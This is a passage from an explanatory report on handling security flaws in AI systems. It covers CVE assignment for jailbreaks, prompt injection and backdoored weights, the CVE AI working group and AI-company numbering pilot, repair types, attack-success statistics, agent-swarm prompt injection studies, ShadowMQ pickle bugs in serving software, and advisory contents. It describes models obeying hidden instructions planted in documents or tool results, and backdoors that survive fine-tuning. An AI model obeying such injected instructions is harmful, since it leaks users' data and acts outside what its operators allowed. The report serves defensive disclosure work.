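| Code that runs on loading | Yes, in the loader or file format | No, it depends on the loader | Operators, by updating the loader or changing format |
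| EchoLeak | Largely, in how the application handled untrusted text and output | The tendency to follow hidden instructions is; this route for leaking data is not | Microsoft could fix it; customers could assess past exposure |
| Jailbreak | Usually not, if the safeguard is part of the model's training | Often, but a given wording may fail on another version | Operators of downloaded models, if a resistant version or filter exists |
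| Backdoored weights | No | No | Anyone with the file, by withdrawing it |
| Hosted service that mixes up sessions | Probably, though customers can't check | No | The provider could fix it; customers could review what they had sent |

NVIDIA's argument is strong for the loader and EchoLeak, where someone can repair the surrounding software without retraining the model. Its claim that an attacked model is only applying its parameters "as trained" is weaker. A program with a memory bug also runs its code as written, but people call it a bug because the result differs from what the developer intended. If a developer trained a model to refuse requests for weapons instructions and it answers them, the model is also not behaving as intended. Cattell and colleagues' model cards would at least give the parties a written statement of that intent to refer to in a dispute.

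All models are vulnerable to jailbreaks, but not necessarily to the same ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks. If a developer does this, the old version of the model has a weakness that the new one lacks. A company that hosts its own model can switch everyone to the new version, but the insurer's downloaded copy will stay as it is until someone replaces it. A notice that names the affected version would help the insurer, whether or not it comes from the CVE Program.

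The comparison with SQL injection is also limited, because database developers have a dependable way to separate commands from data and language models so far have nothing as dependable. A database application that doesn't use that method is plainly at fault. For language models, how the rule on shared functions applies depends on whether there is a secure way to use a model that may follow hidden instructions. If restricting what the model can read and send makes an application safe, each application that lacks those restrictions should get its own ID, much as NVIDIA wants. If no such design is good enough, the rule points towards a single ID for the model. The first reading seems more natural for EchoLeak, but it gets harder to apply as people give agents more access.

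### The case for tracking models too

*On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021) considers what might happen if flaws in trained models, and in the algorithms that produce them, received CVE IDs. Academic researchers already knew a lot about the weaknesses of these algorithms but had no clear way to reach the people running systems that used them. An ID could provide one, even when there was no simple patch. This is an answer to NVIDIA's point about actionability, because an operator who can't repair a model may still decide not to use it for a sensitive task. The paper is a thought experiment, so it can't show how many operators would act on such a notice.

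*Mind the Gap* (Bieringer et al., 2024) also calls for better reporting of AI security problems, but argues that adapting existing disclosure processes will fail because AI systems differ too much from ordinary software. Bieringer and colleagues could therefore accept much of NVIDIA's criticism of model CVEs and still consider present arrangements inadequate.

Backdoored weights are the strongest case for a model-level identifier, because there is a particular file to avoid and people who have already downloaded it need to know. Checking a file's origin helps before the download, but an organisation that checked a file last month won't learn from that check that the publisher's account had been compromised. The case is weaker for jailbreaks, since a catalogue could fill up with slightly different wordings that affect dozens of models. A separate register might suit jailbreaks better, though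 somebody would have to run it and persuade developers to contribute.

### What the CVE AI Working Group has decided

A CVE Program group has been working on these questions since August 2024, according to the security company Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*. The group concluded early on that prompt injections generally don't qualify for a CVE identifier if they only bypass detection, but can qualify if they produce a familiar security weakness, such as exposing personal data. EchoLeak would qualify under this rule.

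The group surveyed its members on whether they would assign an ID in specific example cases. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for 22 January describe the results as "surprisingly mixed". The group was still trying to settle terms such as "model", "system" and "parameters", and planned a series of blog posts with case studies. The notes don't say how many members responded or break down the results by case, so it is hard to tell whether members disagreed about everything or only about a few difficult examples.

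By October the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release AI products. CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that it covered prompt injection and bugs in loading model files, and was meant to clarify when such problems should receive IDs. The group emphasised that most issues arise in the applications that use models. This is close to NVIDIA's view, although "most" allows for exceptions. The board discussed whether to release the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and wanted it to distinguish more precisely between vulnerabilities, general weaknesses and exploits.

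It is unclear whether the CVE Program has since published the playbook. The August 2026 rules contain no separate test for AI, so for now CNAs have to decide these cases using the general rules and their own judgment, and two CNAs could reasonably reach different decisions about the same backdoored model.

### How many CVE records concern AI

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into three categories: Non-AI, AI Supply Chain and Adversarial AI. The agents worked in an actor-critic arrangement, in which one proposes an answer and another criticises it. They then matched the adversarial records to NIST's classification of attacks on machine learning.

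Roughly 2,000 of the records, or about 1.57%, concerned AI. About two-thirds of these, some 1,340 (1.05% of all the records), were traditional vulnerabilities. If all the others were adversarial, they would number about 670.

These proportions are only weak evidence that most AI vulnerabilities are ordinary software problems, because the study counts only what the CVE system has accepted, and the rules already favour weaknesses that resemble traditional ones. A jailbreak that a CNA turned down would never appear in the list, so the study can't show how many model weaknesses people tried to report.

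### Who assigns the ID

The CVE Program's board oversees the top-level roots, which oversee the roots, which in turn oversee the CNAs. CISA and MITRE are top-level roots. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, became a root in November 2025 and wants to become a top-level root, according to Nextgov/FCW's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). By August 2026 there were more than 530 CNAs.

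The CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the supplier, has the right of first refusal. If a vulnerability is already public and the CNA declines to assign an ID or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a root must decide whether the vulnerability is real. If it is, the root has up to 72 hours from learning of the refusal to get another CNA to assign an ID. Under these rules, a supplier's silence should delay the ID by about six days at most, if the root hears about it promptly.

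Getting around a refusal takes longer when the vulnerability is still private. If the CNA says there is no vulnerability, the finder must go through a dispute process. If the CNA agrees there is one but won't assign an ID, another CNA with suitable scope can now assign one without a dispute. MITRE says refusals are common among CNAs that only assign IDs above a certain level of risk.

The CVE Program has also added a rule that a CNA must offer a way to request an ID without restricting the activities needed to assign it and publish the record. A CNA that doesn't do this gives up its right of first refusal. A vendor that accepted vulnerability reports only under an open-ended non-disclosure agreement, like the ones researchers have criticised in jailbreak bounties, could therefore lose control of the ID. The rule would not help with a jailbreak that doesn't count as a vulnerability.

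Many AI tools come from suppliers that are not CNAs. If the tester finds a vulnerability in an MCP server that a single developer wrote and the insurer installed, the request for an ID would probably go to a CNA of last resort, which assigns IDs when no other CNA covers the product or when a root directs it to. MITRE and CISA each run one. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* lists AI and open-source software among the areas its disclosure programme covers.

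MITRE prefers the developer to request the ID. If the developer is unwilling or can't be reached, MITRE will accept a request from the finder, who has to identify the affected product, categorise the vulnerability and state a good-faith belief that it is valid and new. MITRE checks the evidence as far as is practical. It can provide an ID in advance but won't publish the record until the essential details are public elsewhere.

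When MITRE assigns an ID, it does not take over coordination, so the finder still has to deal with the developer. A CNA of last resort also doesn't have to notify suppliers that aren't CNAs or write an advisory. MITRE aims to cover many vulnerabilities rather than describe each one fully, and tends to leave out severity scores and weakness types unless the software proves to be widely used. The insurer could therefore get an ID for the vulnerability in its MCP server without an advisory, a severity score or a weakness type.

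### Reports that nobody clearly owns

The system depends on someone being able to tell which product a vulnerability belongs to. Daniel Larson of CISA said at a CVE Program forum on 30 July that AI tools are making this harder (CVE Program, 2026). They find vulnerabilities in dependencies, the libraries that other software relies on, and in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who should assign the ID.

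For example, a tool might find a vulnerability in the insurer's serving software that comes from a small library that its author abandoned years ago. If the serving software's supplier is a CNA, it must defer to the library's supplier only if that supplier is also a CNA. An abandoned library probably has no such supplier. CNAs should still assign an ID to a vulnerability in a product that no longer receives fixes, but someone has to establish that the library is the right product to name.

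Larson said that CNAs of last resort may have to decide on the basis of incomplete technical information. They depend on suppliers who know the product but may be too busy to check a report in time. In difficult cases, several CNAs of last resort may have to work out who should assign the ID, then transfer the record if the responsible owner turns up later. Growing queues leave less time for this work.

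Participants at the forum described very large increases in work, some tenfold or more, along with duplicate reports and delays in issuing IDs. These figures may not be typical, because people who attend a forum about AI-driven discovery are probably those most affected by it. Ben Edwards of Empirical Security, a security company, looked at publication data for individual CNAs and found signs of recent growth, but warned against drawing conclusions from anecdotes. People still have to review a discovery before it becomes a CVE record.

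### AI companies as numbering authorities

One response is to let the companies that make many of these discoveries assign IDs themselves. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial for leading AI companies. In August 2026, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads CISA's vulnerability response and coordination branch, said selected companies would be able to assign IDs to vulnerabilities they find using their own models, Nextgov/FCW reported. These vulnerabilities will often be in ordinary software. The pilot doesn't change whether a jailbreak or a backdoored model qualifies for an ID.

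A participating company must have people validate what its model finds, provide reproducible evidence and check for duplicates. Before assigning an ID, it also has to find out who else might be responsible:

- If the supplier is a CNA, or another CNA's public listing names it, the AI company can't assign the ID.
- If the product's security policy names a different CNA, the AI company must work with that CNA unless restrictive terms make this impossible.
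- If the supplier isn't a CNA, the AI company must tell it that it can choose any CNA. The AI company can assign the ID and publish the record after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so.

The last provision could be hard on volunteer maintainers. Three days is a short time to read a report, confirm it and learn how CVE assignment works, and the developer of a small MCP server might be away for a week. If an AI company published a record after three days, attackers could also learn of a vulnerability long before users had a fix. NVIDIA took 81 days to release a fix after Wiz reported the Triton chain.

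Other terms of the pilot reduce this danger. Participants must notify suppliers before going public, keep a documented disclosure process for medium and high-severity vulnerabilities, and avoid exposing unfixed ones where they can. They should propose a fix or mitigation when feasible, unless the maintainer has said such proposals are unwelcome. The 72-hour rule permits publication but doesn't require it, so a careful company could wait for a fix. However, the terms don't state how long it should wait for a maintainer who never replies.

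The CVE Program also tells participants not to assign an ID if the vulnerable setup is unsupported or has no meaningful relevance to real-world security. This should keep some trivial discoveries out of the catalogue, but it also gives the AI company considerable discretion over software it didn't write, and the company may misjudge how people use that software. The program recommends that companies concentrate on widely used products, unresponsive suppliers and products without a CNA of their own, areas where the CNAs of last resort now do much of the assigning.

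Neither the pilot's terms nor Cerkovnik's reported remarks name any participants. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* quoted a description of Anthropic as a potential CNA. Becoming a CNA wouldn't by itself put Anthropic in the pilot, because a company can become one just to cover its own products. After the six months, the CVE Program will review the pilot's results and the burden on others, and may extend, change or end the pilot.

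## What counts as a fix for each part of an AI system

A CVE ID lets people refer to a vulnerability, but whether anyone can remove it depends on which part of the system contains it. Spring and colleagues, who imagined giving CVE IDs to trained models, distinguish fixes from mitigations in the usual way. A fix removes the vulnerable code or retires the system that contains it, while a mitigation reduces the harm or makes an attack harder but leaves the vulnerability in place.

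The distinction between a fix and a mitigation is fairly clear for serving software, because an engineer can point to the lines that changed. It is less clear for a model. Developers can change the weights and see that an attack works less often, but they generally can't find the weights responsible and correct only those. Most changes to a model are therefore closer to mitigations, even if the developer calls them fixes.

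### Six kinds of repair

| Repair | Who must act | How the deploying organisation finds out | What can get worse | Can the organisation go back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code release | The vendor or maintainer writes it; the deploying organisation installs it | An advisory, release notes or a scanner | Compatibility with other components; new bugs | Yes, but the vulnerability comes back too |
| Replacement model file | The publisher releases it; the deploying organisation downloads and tests it | The publisher's website, if someone checks it | Accuracy on the organisation's own tasks; resistance to other attacks | Yes, if it kept the old file |
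| Retraining or fine-tuning | Whoever has the weights and suitable training data | It did the work itself, or the publisher describes it | Anything the model learned earlier, including its safeguards | Yes, if it saved the earlier weights |
| Added filter | Whoever runs the model or the application | Its own change history, or the provider's notes | Harmless requests that the filter blocks; speed and cost | Yes, quickly, if it runs the filter |
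| Narrower permissions | Whoever controls the agent's tools and accounts | Its own change history, or the vendor's notes | Tasks that need the lost access | Yes, quickly, if it sets the permissions |
| Change to a remotely hosted model | The host | Often only if the host announces it | Answers, refusals, and prompts written for the old behaviour | Only if the host still offers the old version |

Operators usually undo a code release because it breaks something else, such as a model that needs an older library. They then need temporary protection until they can upgrade again.

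Replacing a model file can look much like a code release. Spring and colleagues mention CVE-2019-8760, a Face ID vulnerability that Apple fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple controls both the model and the software around it, so its customers didn't have to find and test a new model themselves, as an organisation that runs a downloaded model must.

A new model can also be better in one respect and worse in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model so far on an outside test of prompt injection, but that it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A customer who switched to Mythos 5.1 because of a prompt injection problem would also have needed to check how it handled harmful requests.

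Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. If the insurer's assistant follows instructions hidden in claim documents, the insurer could collect such documents, pair each with the right response, and train its downloaded model on the pairs. The model may then resist the wordings it was trained on but still follow others. It may also start to reject ordinary documents that contain a request, such as a letter asking the insurer to send the repair estimate to a garage.

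An added filter is a separate program that checks what goes into the model or comes out of it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable 5.1 has stricter safeguards for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. The weights can still produce what those safeguards block, so an attacker who gets past them reaches the unrepaired model. Filters also block some harmless requests. Anthropic accepted this when it chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters, though it expected them to block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch. An operator that gets many complaints about blocked work might loosen its filter, which could let the original attack through again without any change to the model's version.

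Narrower permissions limit what a successful attack can achieve. If the insurer removes the assistant's ability to email outside addresses, a hidden instruction to email a claimant's file to an outsider will fail even when the model follows it. Software outside the model has to enforce this limit, because an attacker can try to override a prompt that tells the model not to email outsiders. Combinations of permissions also matter. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gives an example: listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine tasks, but together they can amount to a ransomware attack.

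The host of a remote model can change its behaviour without customers noticing. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that made the model less effective at helping people develop other advanced language models. The Hacker News thread *System Card* quotes Anthropic as writing that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Two days after the launch, the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 recorded a revised description, which described a safeguard that falls back to one of Anthropic's Opus models.

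A host could introduce a repair for a vulnerability in the same way, although this safeguard was not a repair. The insurer could detect some of these changes by regularly sending the hosted model the same test questions and comparing the answers, but it wouldn't know whether the host had changed the weights, a filter or the prompt.

### What a clean test result means

Suppose the insurer has fine-tuned its model to resist hidden instructions. To check whether this worked, it runs 300 independent tests using attacks like the one in the original report, and none succeeds.

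Let *p* be the true success rate of these attacks. The probability that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives just under 1%. This is the 95% upper bound, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result. A shortcut, the rule of three, is to divide 3 by the number of tests, which here gives 3/300, or 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the insurer hasn't shown that it is.

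If the true rate is 1% and an attacker also makes 300 independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The two results match because they come from the same equation. If the insurer tests only as many times as the attacker tries, even a test with no successful attacks can't rule out a rate at which the attacker would very likely get through.

The insurer might instead want to show, with 95% confidence, that an attacker with 300 attempts has no more than a 5% chance of success. The true success rate per attempt would then have to be below about 0.017%, and the insurer would need about 17,500 tests with no successes to show this.

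The same formula shows what a partial repair achieves. The table gives the probability of at least one success for different success rates per attempt.

| Independent attempts | At a 20% rate | At a 1% rate | At a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 99% | 18% | 2% |
| 300 | nearly 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 95% |

A repair that lowers an attack's success rate from 20% to 1% helps a lot against an attacker who gets only 20 attempts, for example because each one requires a separate insurance claim, but it helps very little against someone who can run thousands of attempts automatically. Limiting how often each user can query the assistant therefore makes this kind of repair more useful.

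These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that one attempt doesn't affect another. They also assume that the tests resemble what attackers will try, that the system stays the same, and that the insurer recognises every success.

The first assumption may well be wrong. A 1% success rate could mean that every wording works 1% of the time, or that one wording in a hundred works every time. In the second case, an attacker gains nothing by repeating a wording that failed, but can reuse and share one that works.

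Adaptive attackers also violate the assumption that attempts are independent. They look at how the system responded, drop approaches that made no progress and adjust those that nearly worked, so their chance of success can rise from one attempt to the next. The 1% bound applies only to attacks like the ones the insurer tested. If those came from the same collection the insurer used for fine-tuning, the bound may be unreliable for new kinds of attack.

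It can also be hard to tell whether an attack succeeded. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight jailbreak methods on three models with downloadable weights. For attacks written in languages with little available training text, the average success rate was 96.0% when a program judged the answers by matching keywords, and 2.7% when another AI model judged them. If the insurer used keyword matching, it might reject a good repair. A judge that misses successes could produce 300 clean results for a model that is still vulnerable.

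Nguyen and colleagues also sampled 100 responses to each request without changing the wording. The measured success rate reached 100% under keyword matching and 50% under the AI judge. Even an attacker with no skill can benefit from trying again, because a model's output is usually partly random. The researchers recommend reporting both cumulative failure over repeated attempts and a clear definition of success.

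### How well repairs to models have held up

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined 12 recently proposed defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and found ways to defeat all of them. More recent models resist attacks better, but the results depend heavily on the attacker.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide defences against prompt injection into training the model to resist, filtering out attacks, and designing the agent so that an attack can do little. They mainly tested training, and turned off the filters and other outside protections on Google's Gemini models. They built 100 scenarios in which a model used tools to do a task for a user, and one tool returned text containing a hidden instruction. In one, the user wanted to book a tutoring session and the attacker wanted the model to record somebody's blood pressure.

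The attackers were groups of AI agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts per scenario. The weaker attackers used three Gemini Flash models, and the strongest used Gemini 4 Argon. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the model resisted every attempt.

| Model under attack | Weaker attackers, 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, up to 320 attempts |
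|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11–17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70–82% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73–77% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 7–9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7–8% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 3–7% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon did far better than the earlier Gemini models, which shows that developers can make progress on this problem. But a team that tested it with only the weaker attackers would have seen no failures in 100 scenarios. By the rule of three, that result gives an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate. The strongest attacker succeeded in 13% of the scenarios with the same number of attempts. The bound was correct for the weaker attackers, but the team could have inferred very little from it about a stronger one.

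Extra attempts also helped attackers more than they would have if attempts were independent. With independent attempts and a constant success rate in each scenario, an 87% survival rate after 150 attempts would imply a rate of at least 74% after 320. The actual rate was 66%. This fits with attackers learning as they go, although chance could explain some of the gap in a sample of 100.

These figures probably overstate the danger to a complete product. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions for the hidden instructions so that they could measure whether a model follows such instructions separately from whether it recognises harm. A model might refuse a harmful action even after accepting an instruction from the wrong source. A finished product may also have the filters that the researchers turned off.

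Results can also differ between uses of the same model. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 78.6% to 57.1%.

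The attempts on the graphical interface were not independent either, but here the chance of success rose much more slowly than independence would predict. At a constant rate of 17.8% per attempt, an attacker would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. The slower rise suggests that some attacks or targets were much harder than others. The insurer therefore can't estimate its own risk from a developer's single-attempt figure, and has to test the repaired model with the tools and documents its assistant uses.

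### ShadowMQ and the problem of copied code

Repairs to ordinary software are more definite, but they can miss other copies of the same code. In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security, which sells tools for detecting attacks on running software, found a vulnerability in Meta's Llama Stack, a framework for building applications with language models. The same vulnerability later turned up in several other products, and the researchers named the pattern ShadowMQ.

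Serving software often runs a large model across several processes or machines that send each other messages. Many projects use a library called ZeroMQ for this. Its Python version has a convenient function that receives a message and opens it with pickle, which can run code hidden in the message, just as it can with a malicious model file. If the server accepts messages from anyone who can reach it, an attacker can run their own code there by sending one.

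Meta fixed Llama Stack in October 2024. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes how the researchers then found nearly identical code in other serving software. By the time The Hacker News (2025) covered the findings in November 2025, the projects had responded in quite different ways.

| Project | Response | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that carries only data (October 2024) | Older installed versions |
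| vLLM | Moved users to a new engine by default, but did not repair the old one (May 2025) | The old engine, for anyone still using it across several machines |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that each message comes from someone with a secret key (May 2025) | The danger of opening a pickle message from someone who has the key |
| Modular Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format (June 2025) | Older installed versions |
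| SGLang | Made incomplete fixes | Unsafe message handling |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve, a research project | No repair at the time of Oligo's report | The original vulnerability |

The evidence of copying is strongest for SGLang, where the vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM". Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang for its software. The connection to Meta's code is less certain, because the unsafe function comes with the library and several developers could have chosen it independently.

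Oligo lists the vLLM vulnerability as fixed, but according to NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail*, the maintainers "decided not to fix this issue". The repair would have required extensive changes, and the old engine had been off by default since version 0.8.0. The vulnerability also affected only deployments that split a model across several machines in a particular way. The maintainers advised anyone with such a deployment to keep it on a secure network.

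Changing the default protects people who upgrade and leave the settings alone, but not someone who turned the old engine back on, perhaps because their application needed it. The version data also leave it unclear which releases are affected. The advisory from vLLM (2025) lists 0.10.0 as the patched version, while OSV's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) lists 0.8.5.post1 as the last affected version. An operator on version 0.9.0 could get a different answer depending on which they checked.

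NVIDIA fixed its vulnerability with a more conventional release. The CVE record, published by GCVE (2025), lists all versions of TensorRT-LLM before 0.18.2 as affected. Corgea, a security company, has since described other vulnerabilities in the same product that involve unsafe handling of incoming data.

The problem also came up more than once in SGLang. In March 2026, CERT/CC described two vulnerabilities in which SGLang used pickle to load ZeroMQ messages without checking the sender, and a third in a script for replaying crash data. Version 0.5.10 fixed them. Two months later, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) described unsafe pickle handling in another message socket. No patch was available when it was published.

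In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described another case, in a backup component. It again listed no patch, although the maintainers had begun replacing pickle with msgpack more widely. The setting that allowed pickle messages was still on by default. Each earlier patch may have fixed the code it changed while the same mistake remained elsewhere in the project.

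KTransformers, another serving project, had a similar problem. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (April 2026) lists versions through 0.5.3 as affected because a scheduling component opened pickle messages from any sender. OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (July 2026) describes what looks like the same weakness in versions through 0.6.3. According to the second entry, someone who upgraded to 0.6.1 after reading the first would still have been vulnerable. Neither entry identifies copied code as the cause.

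One patch can't fix all these products because each copy of the code has its own maintainers, version numbers and releases. A list of the insurer's installed packages would show SGLang but not the file inside it that came from vLLM. The vulnerabilities also have separate CVE IDs, so a scanner looking for the vLLM vulnerability wouldn't flag SGLang. Someone has to search other projects for the same pattern, as Oligo did, and persuade each maintainer to fix it. Copies in archived projects may never get a patch.

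The number of exposed systems is unclear. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, and some clearly belonged to AI servers in real use. But many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ, and Oligo didn't establish how many of the servers were vulnerable.

### Weights that people have already downloaded

Copies of models present a similar difficulty. A publisher can replace a faulty file on its website with a corrected one, but the copies on other people's machines continue to work as before. The provider of a hosted model can cut off access for everyone, as in the suspension of Fable 5, but a publisher has no comparable way to recall a file from the insurer's server.

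The publisher may not know whom to warn. Spring and colleagues noted in 2020 that there was no list of which vendors used which models or their derivatives. Their example was a T-shirt with a printed pattern that could hide its wearer from two widely used image-recognition models, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2. Developers had produced versions of Faster R-CNN for several programming frameworks, and the YOLOv2 weights had been online since 2016. Warning all the users would have meant tracking down these files and everything people had built from them.

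People make derived models by fine-tuning a model for a particular job, compressing it (storing its weights less precisely), or merging it with another model. The new model starts with the old one's weights, so it can inherit a weakness. A backdoor could survive fine-tuning because the new training examples probably don't contain its trigger, so the training may do little to change how the model responds to it. A derived model may also have a new name that doesn't indicate where it came from.

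Repairing the original model does not fix models already fine-tuned from it. If the publisher of the insurer's base model released corrected weights, the insurer would have to download them, repeat its own fine-tuning, and test the new model for the weakness and for how well it handled ordinary claims. The insurer could keep the previous model in case the new one handled claims badly, but restoring it would bring back the weakness. If a contractor had done the fine-tuning, the insurer might not have the training data and would need the contractor to repeat the work.

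Attackers can download the same weights. They can then test attacks on their own machines as often as they like, without the insurer seeing, and try only the most promising ones on the claims assistant. This would make the insurer's query limits much less useful. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, the three models with downloadable weights in Kurakin and colleagues' tests, resisted the strongest attacker in only 1% of scenarios when it had the full number of attempts. An organisation that runs one of these models would have to rely mostly on filters and narrow permissions that it sets up itself.

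## What an advisory must say, and how it reaches scanners

Once a vendor or maintainer has a fix or mitigation, it has to tell the people who run the product. Many of them never open the advisory and instead see an alert from a scanner, which relies on the CVE record and databases such as the NVD. The advisory has to be clear enough for an engineer to act on, and its main facts have to reach those databases in a form that a scanner can match.

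### The fields of an adequate advisory

| Field | What the deploying organisation needs it for |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Recognising the same vulnerability in scanner results, databases and news of attacks |
| Affected and fixed versions | Finding out whether it has the problem, and which version to install |
| Attack conditions | Judging whether an attacker could reach its system, for example without an account |
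| Impact | Knowing what an attacker could read, change or stop |
| Severity | Comparing the problem with others that are waiting for attention |
| Exploitation status | Moving it to the front of the queue if attackers are already using it |
| Fix | Getting the corrected version from the right place |
| Mitigation | Protecting the system if it can't install the fix yet |
| Revision history | Noticing that an earlier reading of the advisory is out of date |

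Some of these fields may be empty when a maintainer never answers the finder, since nobody else can promise a fixed version.

These fields are usually enough for serving software. An advisory about a model or an agent needs more, because a version number often doesn't describe the system somebody tested. Suppose a researcher finds that hidden instructions in claim documents make the insurer's downloaded model reveal other customers' details. Other organisations that run this model will want to know whether they have the same problem.

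An advisory should first identify the model the researcher tested. One name can cover several files, such as the original weights and compressed copies, so the advisory should include a hash of the file, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if any part of them does. An organisation with a matching hash has the same file, but one without a match may still have a derived model that inherited the weakness. Customers of a hosted model have no file to hash, so the advisory should give the provider's full model name and the dates of the tests.

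The advisory should also describe how the model was accessed, because the same model can have different filters on a website and in a programming interface. It should list the tools that were switched on and the relevant configuration, including the standing prompt and whether a person had to approve the model's actions. An organisation may have the same weakness in its model but be in much less danger if its assistant can't send anything to outsiders.

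Finally, the advisory needs the attack's measured success rate and the number of trials. An attack that succeeds in 12 of 300 independent trials and one that succeeds in 2 of 50 both have a measured rate of 4%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 7% for the first and about 0.5% to 14% for the second.

An advisory that gives an attack success rate should state how many attempts the rate covers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety test results, labels its jailbreak figures as the chance of success within one attempt. In November 2026 it listed 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon on a test about chemical weapons. Without the label, a reader could mistake this for the chance that an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed.

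### The record for a vLLM vulnerability

CVE-2026-22778 is a vulnerability in vLLM, one of the serving programs the insurer could use. It affects versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1. According to NVD, GitHub submitted the record on 2 February 2026.

An attacker sends an invalid image to the part of vLLM that accepts images as well as text. The library that reads images produces an error, and vLLM returns the error message to the attacker. The message contains a heap address, which is the location of some of the program's data in memory.

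The leak matters because operating systems put a program's data in unpredictable places, so that an attacker who can corrupt memory doesn't know which addresses to target. According to the record's description, there are 4 billion possible locations without the leak and about 8 with it, which makes guessing about 500 million times easier. The attacker can then use a second vulnerability, in the software that decodes JPEG2000 images, to run code on the server.

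The description gives a precise version range, names the fixed version, and describes what the attacker sends and could achieve. But an operator can't learn from it whether a server that runs only text models is exposed, or how to protect a server that has to stay on an old version. It also gives no CVE ID for the decoder's vulnerability, which is half of the attack, so the operator can't look up whether they have already fixed it. At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys argued that CVE information should better show how vulnerabilities combine. This record does describe the combination, but only in prose, which a scanner can't use.

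### How Red Hat added its own products

vLLM's version numbers are enough for an organisation that installed vLLM directly. Others get it inside a larger product. Red Hat, which sells supported versions of open-source software, includes vLLM in AI products that have their own version numbers. On 29 June 2026 the record listed them as follows.

| Red Hat product | Status |
|---|---|
| AI Inference Server 3.2 | Affected |
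| AI Inference Server 3.3 | Affected |
| OpenShift AI 2.25 | Affected |
| OpenShift AI 3.3 | Affected |
| Enterprise Linux AI 3 | Affected |
| AI Inference Server (general entry) | Unaffected |
| OpenShift AI (general entry) | Unaffected |

The general entries are easy to misread. A customer running version 3.2 who looks up "Red Hat AI Inference Server" and stops at the first match might find "unaffected". The June revision changed the general entry for that product from "affected" to "unaffected", and added version 3.3 and links to three Red Hat advisories. Someone who read the record only in March would have missed these changes.

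A package marked "affected" may still have a fix. For each package inside these products, Red Hat sets a default status and lists exceptions. In AI Inference Server 3.2, for example, the vLLM package for NVIDIA chips is affected by default but unaffected from build 1772160593 onwards. A scanner can't compare that build number with vLLM's version number, 0.14.1, so it needs Red Hat's data to recognise a fixed copy.

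The build numbers appear to be times in seconds since the start of 1970. If so, Red Hat made the repaired 3.2 build on 27 February, 25 days after the record appeared, and the repaired 3.3 builds on 25 June, 143 days after it. The 143-day figure may overstate how long customers were exposed, because the record doesn't show when they first received version 3.3.

A supplier normally can't edit another organisation's CVE record. Red Hat was able to add its products through a pilot that lets suppliers attach their own status information to the record for a component they use. The June changes carry the pilot's label, "redhat-SADP", where SADP stands for Supplier Authorized Data Publisher. The CVE Program's board discussed the pilot in September 2025, using the example of Microsoft adding its products to a record about curl. Members wanted to make sure that the original project wasn't surprised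 to find other companies' data on its record.

This helps most when the supplier is as thorough as Red Hat. If a small software company builds vLLM into a claims product and adds nothing to the record, its customers have to find out for themselves that the product contains vLLM.

### Formats and names that programs can read

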